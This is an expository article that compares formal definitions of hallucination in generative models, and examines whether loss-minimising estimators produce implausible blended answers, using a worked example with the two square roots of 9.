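# Formal definitions of hallucination, and whether models that minimise their loss still give implausible outputs

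## Losses, optimal predictions and outputs

In machine learning, a hallucination is an output that looks like a good answer but matches nothing real, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote or a photograph of a hand with six fingers. Hallucinations come from generative models, which learn from many examples to produce new text, images or sound. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the examples. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* that even a model with the smallest possible loss would hallucinate. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the model predicts, which may be one answer or a probability for every answer.

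### A question with two correct answers

The request "Give a number whose square is 9" has two correct answers, 3 and −3. If 60% of the people who answer it in writing write 3 and 40% write −3, those frequencies are the true conditional distribution, meaning the probabilities of all possible outputs given one input. Its support, the set of outputs with positive probability, contains only 3 and −3. The distribution has two modes, or peaks, one at each correct answer.

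A model trained on such answers predicts a distribution that may differ from the true one. For example, it might give a probability of 55% to 3, 40% to −3 and 5% to 81, the answer of someone who squares 9 by mistake.

The user sees one output and neither distribution. A decoding rule turns the predicted distribution into that output. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes the two basic rules for language models. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring option, so here it always gives 3. Sampling draws an option according to the probabilities, so here it gives 81 one time in twenty on average. Engineers can also sharpen the distribution before sampling with a setting called temperature, which doesn't change the model's parameters or loss. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so 81 then comes up about once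 in 186 draws.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines the true distribution of text as the relative frequency of each passage among all passages of its length, so a high probability means that a passage is typical, not necessarily correct. If one writer in twenty answered 81, then 81 would belong to the support and a perfect model of the text would give it a probability of 5%.

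### The best single answer

A point prediction is a single output value for an input. Its expected loss is the loss averaged over the true distribution of outcomes. The optimal estimator, which many papers call "Bayes-optimal", is the predictor with the smallest possible expected loss when there is no limit on data or model size. Without those limits, one can work out its prediction for each input separately.

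The most familiar loss is squared error, the squared distance between prediction and outcome. Write Y for the random outcome, m for its mean given the input, and c for the guess. Then

E[(c − Y)²] = (c − m)² + 2(c − m)·E[m − Y] + E[(m − Y)²].

The middle term is zero, because m is the mean of Y. The last term is the variance of Y, which does not depend on c. That leaves (c − m)², which is smallest when c = m. So the optimal estimator under squared error is the conditional mean. The same argument applies to each coordinate in a list of numbers, so the optimal prediction for an image is the conditional mean of each pixel.

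In the example the mean is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6. The square of 0.6 is 0.36, so the best possible guess under squared error is a wrong answer that no one ever wrote. Other losses rank the guesses differently:

| Guess | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of missing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| −3 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 8.64 | 2.88 | 1 |
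| 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Under absolute error, the distance between guess and outcome, the best guess is the median, 3. The last column shows expected zero-one loss, where any wrong guess has a loss of 1. The best guess is then the most likely answer, again 3. Minimising absolute error doesn't always rule out implausible guesses, though. If the two answers were equally common, every number from −3 to 3 would be a median, and guessing 0 would give the same expected absolute error as guessing 3.

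*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) develops the general theory that the best point prediction is a summary of the distribution that depends on the loss, so a forecaster who does not know the loss cannot know which prediction is best. A simulation in the paper compares three forecasters of a volatile asset price. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true conditional mean, the optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician. The optimist does best when the absolute error is divided by the forecast.

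Changing the loss does not necessarily change the summary. Gneiting cites Savage's 1971 result that, under mild conditions, the mean is an optimal guess for exactly those losses of the form φ(y) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(y − c), where y is the outcome, c is the guess and φ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Squared error is the case φ(y) = y², and 0.6 is still an optimal guess under all of the infinitely many others.

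The highest peak of a distribution is harder to obtain by minimising a loss. When there are finitely many possible answers, the most probable one minimises the expected zero-one loss. On a continuous scale, a guess almost never matches the outcome exactly, so the loss has to count a guess as correct if it falls within some distance of the outcome. The best guess is then the midpoint of the interval that holds the most probability among those twice that distance wide. Gneiting left open whether any loss has the exact peak as its strict optimum. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) reports Heinrich's 2014 proof that no loss does if the true distribution may have any density at all.

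### The best predicted distribution

Most language models learn to predict a distribution, and the usual loss for that is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. Let p be the true distribution and q the predicted one. The expected cross-entropy is H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, and a model that predicts p itself has the expected loss H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the entropy of p. Gibbs' inequality states that no other prediction does better. The proof needs only the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Summing over the outputs that have positive true probability,

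H(p) − H(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − 1 ≤ 0.

Equality requires qᵢ = pᵢ for every i, so the true distribution is the only minimiser. The gap H(p, q) − H(p) is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much a wrong prediction adds to the expected loss. The model that gives 5% to 81 has an expected loss of 0.725, compared with 0.673 for the true distribution, and the whole difference comes from giving 3 a probability 5 percentage points too low. A model that put all its probability on 3 would have an infinite expected loss, because −3 occurs and the model would give it no probability.

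The same argument applies to whole passages of text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Aboulalaâ shows that fitting the distribution over passages is the same task as fitting every next-token prediction, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. Because of this weighting, a model can be badly wrong about a rare question while its average loss barely rises.

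A loss on predicted distributions is proper if predicting the true distribution minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a list that has 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the theory with the sign reversed, treating scores as rewards, so cross-entropy appears there as its negative, the logarithmic score.

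The zero-one loss, applied to the top choice of a predicted distribution, is proper but not strictly proper. If the answer is 3 with probability 60% and −3 otherwise, a forecast of 51% for 3 and one of 100% for 3 are both wrong 40% of the time, so they have the same expected loss. Some natural-looking scores are not proper at all. One example is a reward equal to the probability given to what occurred. A forecaster who gives q to 3 and the rest to −3 then expects a reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1, even though the true probability of 3 is 60%.

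Whether a loss is proper or strictly proper determines what its minimisers look like. Properness alone guarantees only that the truth is among them. Gneiting proves that any loss on point predictions becomes a proper loss on distributions if one applies it to the matching summary of the predicted distribution. Squared error, measured from the mean of the prediction, is therefore proper, but it gives the same expected loss to every predicted distribution with a mean of 0.6, including one that puts all its probability on 0.6.

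So "optimal" has two meanings. For a point prediction, it means the best single value under the chosen loss, which may be an answer that never occurs. For a predicted distribution under a strictly proper loss, it means the true distribution. The name of the loss does not determine which meaning applies. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) lists squared error on yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy as a proper loss. Squared error is proper there because the mean of a label that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" is the probability of "yes". If the answer is 3 with probability 0.6 and −3 otherwise, the optimal prediction of the number under squared error is 0.6, which is never the answer. The optimal prediction for the label "the answer is 3" is also 0.6, which is the correct probability that the answer is 3.

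### How models produce an output

A language model computes a predicted distribution for the next token, a decoding rule picks one token from it, and both steps repeat with that token added to the input. A diffusion model, the usual kind for images, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture is left. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as solving a differential equation from noise to data.

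Diffusion models are trained with squared error, but their outputs need not be averages of the possible answers. They learn the score function, the gradient of the log density of noisy data, which indicates the direction in which more probable data lie. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) explains that training can use a mean-squared error because the score is a conditional expectation given the noisy data. The relevant mean is that of the clean data given a noisy version of them, and it changes as the noise decreases. Suppose the answers 3 and −3 are equally likely, and adding Gaussian noise produces a value of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the mean of the clean value is about 0.09, a blend of both answers. If the standard deviation is 1, the mean is about 2.99, close to one of them. Early steps therefore move towards a compromise, and later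 steps move towards one of the answers.

### Three sources of error

No real model is an optimal estimator. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the distance between the two into three parts. Let f* be the optimal estimator, f_F the best predictor that the chosen family of models contains, f_n the member of that family with the lowest loss on the training examples, and f̃ the model that training actually delivers. With E for expected loss,

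E(f̃) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the model cannot express the true distribution. In that case, Gibbs' inequality does not guarantee that minimising the loss recovers the truth. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, a simple method whose predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve. The "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the "yes" cases between −1 and 3, in equal numbers. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match these steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is not even calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities disagree with the true frequencies. The model could have made a calibrated prediction of one half everywhere, but that prediction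 has a higher loss.

The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from limited data. If ten training answers contain eight 3s and two −3s, predicting 80% and 20% gives the lowest training loss. Under the true probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected cross-entropy of that prediction is 0.105 above the minimum. An unlimited model that minimised its training loss would reproduce the training collection and, as Aboulalaâ points out, give probability zero to any new text. "Minimising the loss" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether the loss is averaged over the training examples or over the true distribution.

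The third bracket is the optimisation error, which remains when training stops before it has found the minimum. Bottou and Bousquet show that accepting some of this error can help when computing time is the bottleneck, because a rough method that processes more examples can reach a lower expected loss than an exact method that processes fewer. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the same three types of error for modern neural networks, but they measure the optimisation error on the training data and bound the total instead of splitting it exactly.

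A larger family of models reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more data reduces. Neither a larger family nor more data changes E(f*), the loss of the optimal estimator. In the example, this minimum loss is 8.64 for squared error on the numbers and 0.673 for cross-entropy. A predictor that reaches the minimum squared error always outputs 0.6, while one that reaches the minimum cross-entropy and decodes by sampling outputs either 3 or −3 each time.

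## How hallucination is defined formally

Researchers have defined hallucination in many ways. The definitions differ mainly in what they compare an output with, such as the contents of Wikipedia or the state of a chessboard. If a model is asked to "Give a number whose square is 9", it could answer 0.6, which is a blend of the two correct answers, 3 and −3, or 81, which is a fluent mistake. Both answers are wrong, but whether they are hallucinations depends on the definition.

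The everyday meaning of "hallucination" has also shifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In research on summarisation, it came to mean any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Researchers then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be checked against it. Many recent papers use the word for any fluent text that is factually wrong.

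We will test each definition on the outputs 3, −3, 0.6 and 81, using two versions of the data. In the clean version, 60% of writers answer 3 and 40% answer −3. In the flawed version, 5% of writers square 9 by mistake and answer 81, while 57% answer 3 and 38% answer −3.

### Sets of valid outputs

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from a finite set Y of "factoids", meaning arbitrary but plausible pieces of information, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Let p be the distribution of factoids in documents and g their distribution in the model's output. Then

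F = supp(p) ∪ {⊥},  H = Y \ F,  hallucination rate = g(H).

A fact is any factoid with a positive probability of appearing in a document. The symbol ⊥, which stands for a text with no factoid, also counts as a fact, and everything else in Y is a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala measure how often a model hallucinates rather than whether it ever does, because language models commonly assign every string a positive probability, and all such models eventually hallucinate.

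With clean data, 3 and −3 are facts, while 0.6 and 81 are hallucinations. With flawed data, 81 becomes a fact. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, stress that this framework has no semantic notion of truth. A model trained on text from Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by assuming that documents contain no falsehoods. They add that the results would still hold if F were an arbitrary set of facts, but would need more notation. They would also exclude arithmetic from Y, because a model can learn its rules, and a mistake there may be a reasoning error rather than a hallucination. The number question therefore only stands in for an arbitrary fact with two correct answers, such as the phone number of someone who has two phones.

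Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separate truth from frequency. They divide the set X of plausible strings into a valid set V and an error set E, and define the error rate of a model p̂ as

err = p̂(E) = Pr[x ∈ E], with x drawn from p̂.

For hallucinations, E contains the plausible strings with at least one plausible falsehood. A reply such as "I don't know" can belong to V, so abstaining is not necessarily an error. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. All three dates belong to E, as does the answer 81, no matter how many writers believe it.

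The theorems in that paper still assume error-free training data, p(E) = 0. The bound therefore also applies to another popular definition, which counts anything not grounded in the training data as a hallucination, because correct data cannot support a false statement. The paper's own definition misses some outputs because X contains only plausible strings. If 0.6 is too odd for anyone to take seriously as an answer, it lies outside X and is neither valid nor an error.

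The same four authors published the work in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its abstract describes hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", but the error rate in the preprint has no term for confidence. A wrong birthday counts as a full error even if the model gave that date a probability of 1 in 365 and sampled it by chance.

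For robots, physics can decide what is valid. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, study systems that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their test f_phys(s, a) equals 1 if carrying out action a in state s respects the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. An action that scores 0 is a hallucination, and its probability is

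H(s, c) = Pr[f_phys(s, π(c, Z)) = 0],

where the policy π produces an action from the context c and random noise Z. In one of their examples, a robot can reach a microwave by passing a kitchen island on the left or on the right. A blend of the two routes runs into the island. The test applies to every moment of a movement, so a path that ends in a safe place but passes through a wall also fails.

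A robot that drives safely to the wrong appliance passes this test. Soh and Lim therefore define a plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint at some step or ends outside the set of goal states. This definition is unusually broad because it counts every failure to complete a task as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call such a failure a planning error if the robot represented the room correctly but chose the wrong actions.

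Even once the valid set is fixed, hallucinations can be counted in more than one way. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) considers an algorithm that produces strings from a target language one after another. The usual requirement is that its errors stop after some finite time. The paper also considers a weaker requirement, which allows errors to continue forever if they become so rare that their rate is zero. For example, an algorithm that erred at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 1,000 errors in its first million steps and infinitely many overall, but the fraction of wrong steps would tend to zero. The paper also compares the set of correct strings with the set of incorrect ones, so that an algorithm cannot improve its score by repeating one safe string.

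### Low probability and likely regions

Nobody has a list of all valid images, so researchers who work on image models often define hallucinations by probability. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, use a threshold ε on the density of the data:

H_ε = {x : p_data(x) ≤ ε}.

The hallucination probability is the total probability that the model gives to this set. With ε = 0, the hallucinations are the outputs where the data density is zero. A Gaussian density never reaches zero, so for Gaussian data the paper uses a very small positive ε and calls the region outside the set the "effective support". It also divides the acceptable outputs into memorised ones, which are close to a training example, and generalised ones, which are not. This division makes it possible to check whether a remedy for hallucinations merely makes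 the model copy its training data.

For the number question, where outputs have probabilities rather than densities, setting ε = 0.01 makes 0.6 a hallucination under both versions of the data. The answer 81 is a hallucination only with clean data, because its 5% probability in the other version is above the threshold.

Bhosale and colleagues cannot calculate the density of real photographs, so their experiments use other tests. Points drawn from a mixture of Gaussians must lie within a "six-sigma" region around the peaks. Human annotators judge pictures of hands, a classifier checks handwritten digits, and programmed rules check playing cards and chess positions. Most of these tests check validity, so a legal chess position that almost never occurs would pass even though it is a hallucination by the density definition.

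Instead of fixing a density, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, fix how much probability the acceptable region must hold. They study in-context learning, in which a model reads several solved examples in its prompt and then answers a new question x. They assume that a hidden mechanism f generates the answers. A set A(f, x) is (1 − ε)-likely if

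P(Y ∈ A(f, x) | f, x) ≥ 1 − ε,

and an answer is a hallucination if it falls outside the chosen set. In a regression with Gaussian noise and ε = 0.05, for example, the set could be the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Many sets meet this condition, and some are poor choices. One is the interval between those percentiles, which for the clean data runs from −3 to 3 and so contains 0.6. Jesson and colleagues usually use the set of answers whose log probability is at least the ε-quantile of log probabilities under the mechanism. In the example, that set is {3, −3}, so 0.6 is a hallucination. With the flawed data, 81 is excluded when ε is 0.1 but is just common enough to be included when ε is 0.05.

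The true hallucination rate is the probability that an answer drawn from the model's prediction falls outside A(f*, x), where f* is the actual mechanism. Nobody observes f*, so Jesson and colleagues define the posterior hallucination rate, which averages over the mechanisms that remain possible given the examples D in the prompt:

h_ε(x) = E[h*_ε(F, x) | D],

where h*_ε is the true rate and F is a mechanism drawn from the posterior distribution.

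Suppose the examples leave a 60% chance that the mechanism always gives 3 and a 40% chance that it always gives −3. The model then predicts 3 with 60% probability and −3 with 40%. If the first mechanism is the real one, 40% of sampled answers are hallucinations, and if the second is, 60% are. The posterior hallucination rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Now suppose that a single known mechanism gives both answers in those proportions. The model's prediction is the same, but the posterior hallucination rate is zero. The measure thus distinguishes a question with two correct answers from a question with one correct answer that the examples leave uncertain.

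Because a language model does not directly provide a posterior over mechanisms, the estimator has the model extend the list of examples with question–answer pairs of its own. A long enough list effectively determines one mechanism. The procedure then draws an answer using only the original examples and checks whether it is among the least likely ε of answers given the extended list. It repeats this for many extensions and many answers, and averages the results. The method assumes that the model predicts as a Bayesian reasoner would. Jesson and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found tasks where this assumption fails, but in their own tests on Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models the estimates matched the observed error rates well.

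One illustration shows how much the result depends on the mechanism. The prompt contains news snippets labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, and the last snippet is about canoeists. Llama-2-7B gave a wrong label in six of 24 responses. Some of the wrong labels were "Olympics", which is not a false description of the story and is wrong only because the examples imply a different set of labels.

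### Hidden causes of an answer

Liu, Hu and colleagues also use hidden causes, but they ask whether any of them could explain the output. A latent state is an unobserved condition, such as "cat" or "dog", that settles which kind of answer is meant. Write fᵢ for the probability or density of outputs to an input X under state Zᵢ. An estimate A*(X) is a δ-hallucination if

fᵢ(A*(X)) ≤ δ for every state i,

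where δ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If someone asks for a picture of an animal, a good cat is likely under "cat" and that is enough. An image halfway between a cat and a dog is unlikely under both. The introduction to the paper describes the idea as falling outside a "δ-neighborhood" of every plausible outcome, which suggests a distance, but the formal definition uses only probability or density.

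This is a more lenient test than a threshold on the overall distribution. The overall probability of an output is an average of its probabilities under the states, weighted by how common each state is, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An output with an overall probability above δ is therefore never a δ-hallucination. The reverse does not hold, because an answer that is rare overall can still be likely in its own context. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common states, each with its own single answer, so that every answer has an overall probability of 0.001. At a threshold of 0.01, all of them are hallucinations under the density definition, but none is a δ-hallucination because each has probability 1 under its own state.

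Common mistakes also do not count as δ-hallucinations. With flawed data, 81 has an overall probability of 5%, so its probability must be at least 5% under at least one latent state, and no choice of states can make it a hallucination at δ = 0.01. In other cases the choice of states matters a great deal, and the definition does not specify it. With a single state, δ-hallucination is the same as falling below a density threshold, while with a separate state for each possible answer, nothing that occurs in the data can be a hallucination.

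A model might draw a flawless cat for a user who wanted a dog. If "dog" is the true mechanism, the cat is a hallucination by Jesson and colleagues' definition but not a δ-hallucination.

### The correct function and the confident judgement

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, leave probability out altogether. They suppose a computable function f, meaning one that some program can calculate, where f(s) is the only correct output for the input s. Let h⁽ⁱ⁾ be the language model after i training examples. The model h hallucinates with respect to f if

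for every i there is an input s with h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s).

Under this definition, hallucination is a property of a model over its whole course of training, not of any single output. One wrong answer at each stage is enough, so a model that ends up wrong about a single string can qualify, as can one that is wrong about everything. This makes it easier to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but harder to draw practical conclusions from the proof.

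The function f also allows only one answer to the number question, so if f(s) = 3, then −3 is an error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) removes this restriction by replacing f with an "acceptable map" F₀, which assigns a set of correct outputs to each input. A model h hallucinates on s if h(s) is not in F₀(s).

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) defines similar measures for models that predict distributions. "Straying" is the total probability of all incorrect outputs. "Distortion" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the ideal one, or its excess cross-entropy. With clean data as the ideal, the model from the previous section that gives 5% to 81 has a straying of 0.05 and a distortion of about 0.052. A model that always answers 3 is never wrong, so its straying is zero, but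 its distortion is infinite.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) defines hallucination for judgements about claims instead of generated text. The universe U contains plausible claims without any pattern, such as phone numbers attached to names, and the known facts form a small subset K. For each claim i, the model returns a confidence x̂ᵢ between 0 and 1 that i belongs to K. A hallucination is a high confidence in a claim outside K. One version of the problem has no fixed cut-off for "high", and the error on a claim outside K is −ln(1 − x̂ᵢ), so a confidence of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and 0.9 gives 2.30. In the other version, the model accepts or rejects each claim, and a hallucination is a false acceptance.

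On this view, 81 is a hallucination only if the model is confident that 81 is correct. A model that considers 81 unlikely but occasionally samples it is hallucinating by Kalai and colleagues' definition, but not by Guo and Li's. Guo and Li also adopt a closed-world assumption, which treats every claim outside the known facts as a non-fact. A model therefore hallucinates if it confidently accepts a true phone number that nobody taught it. The assumption makes a perfect score possible in principle, because the model only has to recognise a finite list of facts.

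### A reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that all the earlier definitions fit one template. It starts with a reference world model W = (S, H, R), where S contains the possible states of the world, H the possible histories of interaction and R the rules for which combinations can occur. A view function V selects the part of this world that is relevant to the input x, and a conflict policy P determines which source prevails when two disagree. Together they support a truth function T, which labels any claim true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of separate claims in an output y, then

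y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for some c in C(y).

The conflict policy can determine whether a reply counts as a hallucination. For example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the prompt is the authority, but correct if the real world is. In another example, a news article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion and missed expectations. A summary that gives the right revenue but says it beat expectations counts as a hallucination as a whole because of that one false claim.

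In some worlds, a program can check every claim. In chess, for example, it can use the position and the rules to check whether White can capture the black queen in one move. The researcher can also vary the model's input, for instance by giving it the current board with or without the earlier moves.

The template easily covers definitions based on sets of valid outputs, since a list of correct answers is a simple reference world. The claim that it includes all prior definitions is less convincing. Older work on summaries counted a true statement as a hallucination if the source did not support it. Under the template, such a statement may be "unknown", which does not make it a hallucination unless the designer decides to label unsupported claims false. Xu and colleagues' definition applies to a model at every stage of its training rather than to a single output. Guo and Li's definition concerns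 a confidence score that the user may never see, whereas the template considers only observable claims. Applying the template to a picture of a blurred animal also requires someone to decide first which claims to attribute to the picture.

The definition also doesn't fully match its explanation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues describe hallucination as an inaccurate internal picture of the world, and they want to exclude cases where a model represents its uncertainty internally but has learned to give confident answers anyway. The formula depends only on the output, so it includes those cases whenever the confident answer is false. They acknowledge that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by overstating what it can infer from partial information.

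### The example under each definition

The table below uses thresholds of 0.01 and a region that holds at least 90% of the probability. It takes 3 as the single correct output in Xu and colleagues' framework, treats 0.6 as a plausible claim, and replaces Soh and Lim's physical test with squaring the answer. The answer 3 is acceptable in every row.

| What the output is compared with | −3 | 0.6 | 81, clean data | 81, flawed data |
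|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support of the documents (Kalai and Vempala) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | accepted |
| Valid set (Kalai and colleagues) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| Validity test (Soh and Lim) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| Density threshold (Bhosale and colleagues) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | accepted |
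| Likely region (Jesson and colleagues) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| Latent states (Liu, Hu and colleagues) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | accepted |
| One correct function (Xu and colleagues) | error | error | error | error |
| Confidence in a non-fact (Guo and Li) | accepted | only if confident | only if confident | only if confident |
| Reference world of arithmetic (Liu, Gangal and colleagues) | accepted | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |

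There is little disagreement about the blend. The main dispute is over whether 81 is a hallucination when some of the data contain it. Definitions that use only the distribution of the data measure how typical an output is, so they may not count a popular misconception as a hallucination. The likely region excludes 81 here only because 81 is rarer than the 10% that the region may leave out. At ε = 0.05, the region would include 81.

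Definitions that use an outside standard of truth don't have this problem, but someone has to supply that standard, which is easy for arithmetic or chess. For open questions, Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest a bounded source such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and they concede that this measures consistency with the source rather than absolute truth. With such a source, their definition is close to Das and Srivastava's Wikipedia example, except that a statement missing from the source can count as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination.

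### Fixed thresholds in many dimensions

A threshold of δ = 0.01 seems reasonable when there are three or four possible answers, but it fails for images and other outputs made of many numbers. A density is a probability per unit of volume, and the highest density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is (2π)^(−d/2). That is 0.40 in one dimension, 0.0101 in five and 0.0040 in six. In six or more dimensions, every possible output therefore counts as a hallucination, even if there is only one latent state and the model outputs its most likely value, the exact centre of the distribution.

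The result also depends on the units. If each of the ten numbers has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the peak density is ten billion times higher, at about a million. With δ = 0.01, only about 6 in 100,000 outputs drawn from the true distribution now count as hallucinations. Switching ten measurements of length from centimetres to decimetres would have the same effect, although the lengths themselves would be unchanged.

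One could choose a much smaller threshold, as Bhosale and colleagues do, but it would have to be different for each kind of output and well below the peak density. In ten dimensions, half of all draws from the standard Gaussian have a density below about one millionth, which is a hundredth of the density at the centre.

Text has no units, but long texts have the same problem, because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a passage's probability would fall below 0.01 after 44 tokens, which is a couple of sentences. The chess pictures of Bhosale and colleagues represent at least 10⁴⁴ possible positions, so if all were equally likely, each would have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁴. Latent states help only if they specify nearly every detail. If a latent state specifies only that the picture should show a cat, the cat's pose, its fur and the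 background can still vary.

A region defined by the probability it holds avoids these difficulties, because its threshold adjusts to the distribution. For the standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, the densest region that holds 95% of the probability is a ball with a radius of 4.28 around the centre. The density at its edge is about 10⁻⁸, but nobody has to choose that number. A change of units multiplies every density by the same constant, so it adds the same amount to each log density and to the quantile that serves as the cut-off. The comparison between them stays the same. (A transformation that stretches some outputs more than others can change the shape of the region, though the new region still holds 95%.)

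This approach also limits the error rate of a perfect model. If a model samples from the true distribution, at most a fraction ε of its outputs fall outside the region, in any number of dimensions. With a fixed density threshold, that fraction can be anything from zero to one.

However, a region of this kind may exclude rare outputs whether or not they are correct. If a question has hundreds of correct answers and the least common ones have a combined probability of 3%, all of those can be hallucinations at ε = 0.05, even though a valid set would include them. The likely region therefore solves the problem of scale, but membership in it still depends on how typical an answer is.

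### Severity and context

Nearly all these definitions classify an output or a claim as either a hallucination or not. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter objects that this is too simple for real use. Reiter's example is a system that summarises doctor-patient consultations. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate care, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably do little harm. A system that hallucinates more often may therefore be better if fewer of its errors are serious.

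This part of the objection is easy to accommodate mathematically. A hallucination rate is an average in which every error has a weight of 1, but the weight can instead depend on the error. Suppose a serious error has a weight of 10 and a minor one has a weight of 1. A system with one serious error and six minor ones then has a total of 16, compared with 32 for a system with three serious errors and two minor ones, although the first makes more errors. Agreeing on the weights is difficult because they depend on who will use the text and for what, which none of the definitions above specifies.

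True but misleading statements are harder to classify. A basketball report said that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies, and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count anything that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. A definition based on a set of valid statements could count the sentence about Thomas as valid. Under the template of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, whether it is a hallucination depends on whether C(y) contains only the number of points or also the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies.

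Checking claims one at a time can also miss contradictions. Reiter mentions a medical summary that reports both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with a history of colon cancer. One of these claims must be false, but if the reference world has no information about the family, each is "unknown" by itself, and the summary passes unless the evaluator also checks the claims together.

Readers sometimes disagree about what a sentence means. For example, they disagreed about whether it was a hallucination to say that a basketball team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, because some took the word to mean three players and others two. They may also disagree about whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". An evaluator has to choose one reading to label such sentences true or false, and a different choice can change the measured hallucination rate even if the model stays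 the same.

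## The view that minimising the loss itself produces implausible outputs

Liu, Hu and colleagues attribute hallucination to the training objective, whereas most explanations attribute it to a shortage of resources such as data, memory or computing time. They argue that even a model with unlimited capacity and the smallest possible loss would give implausible answers to questions with several correct ones, because the loss is lower for a compromise between the correct answers, while people want one of them.

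### Averages of correct answers

The observation behind this argument appears in *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994). Bishop showed that a neural network trained with squared error approximates the conditional mean of its targets, and warned that the mean of several correct values need not be correct. The warning applies especially to inverse problems, where one infers a cause from its effect and more than one cause may fit.

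Bishop's simplest demonstration uses 1,000 pairs of numbers that satisfy x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) + noise, where t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A network with five hidden units learned to predict x from t very well. A network trained on the same pairs to predict t from x fit poorly, even after careful tuning. If x is 0.35, for example, t must lie either between 0.09 and 0.18 or between 0.56 and 0.75. The conditional mean of t is about 0.49, which falls between the two ranges. At x = 0.5, however, the mean is 0.5, which is a possible value of t.

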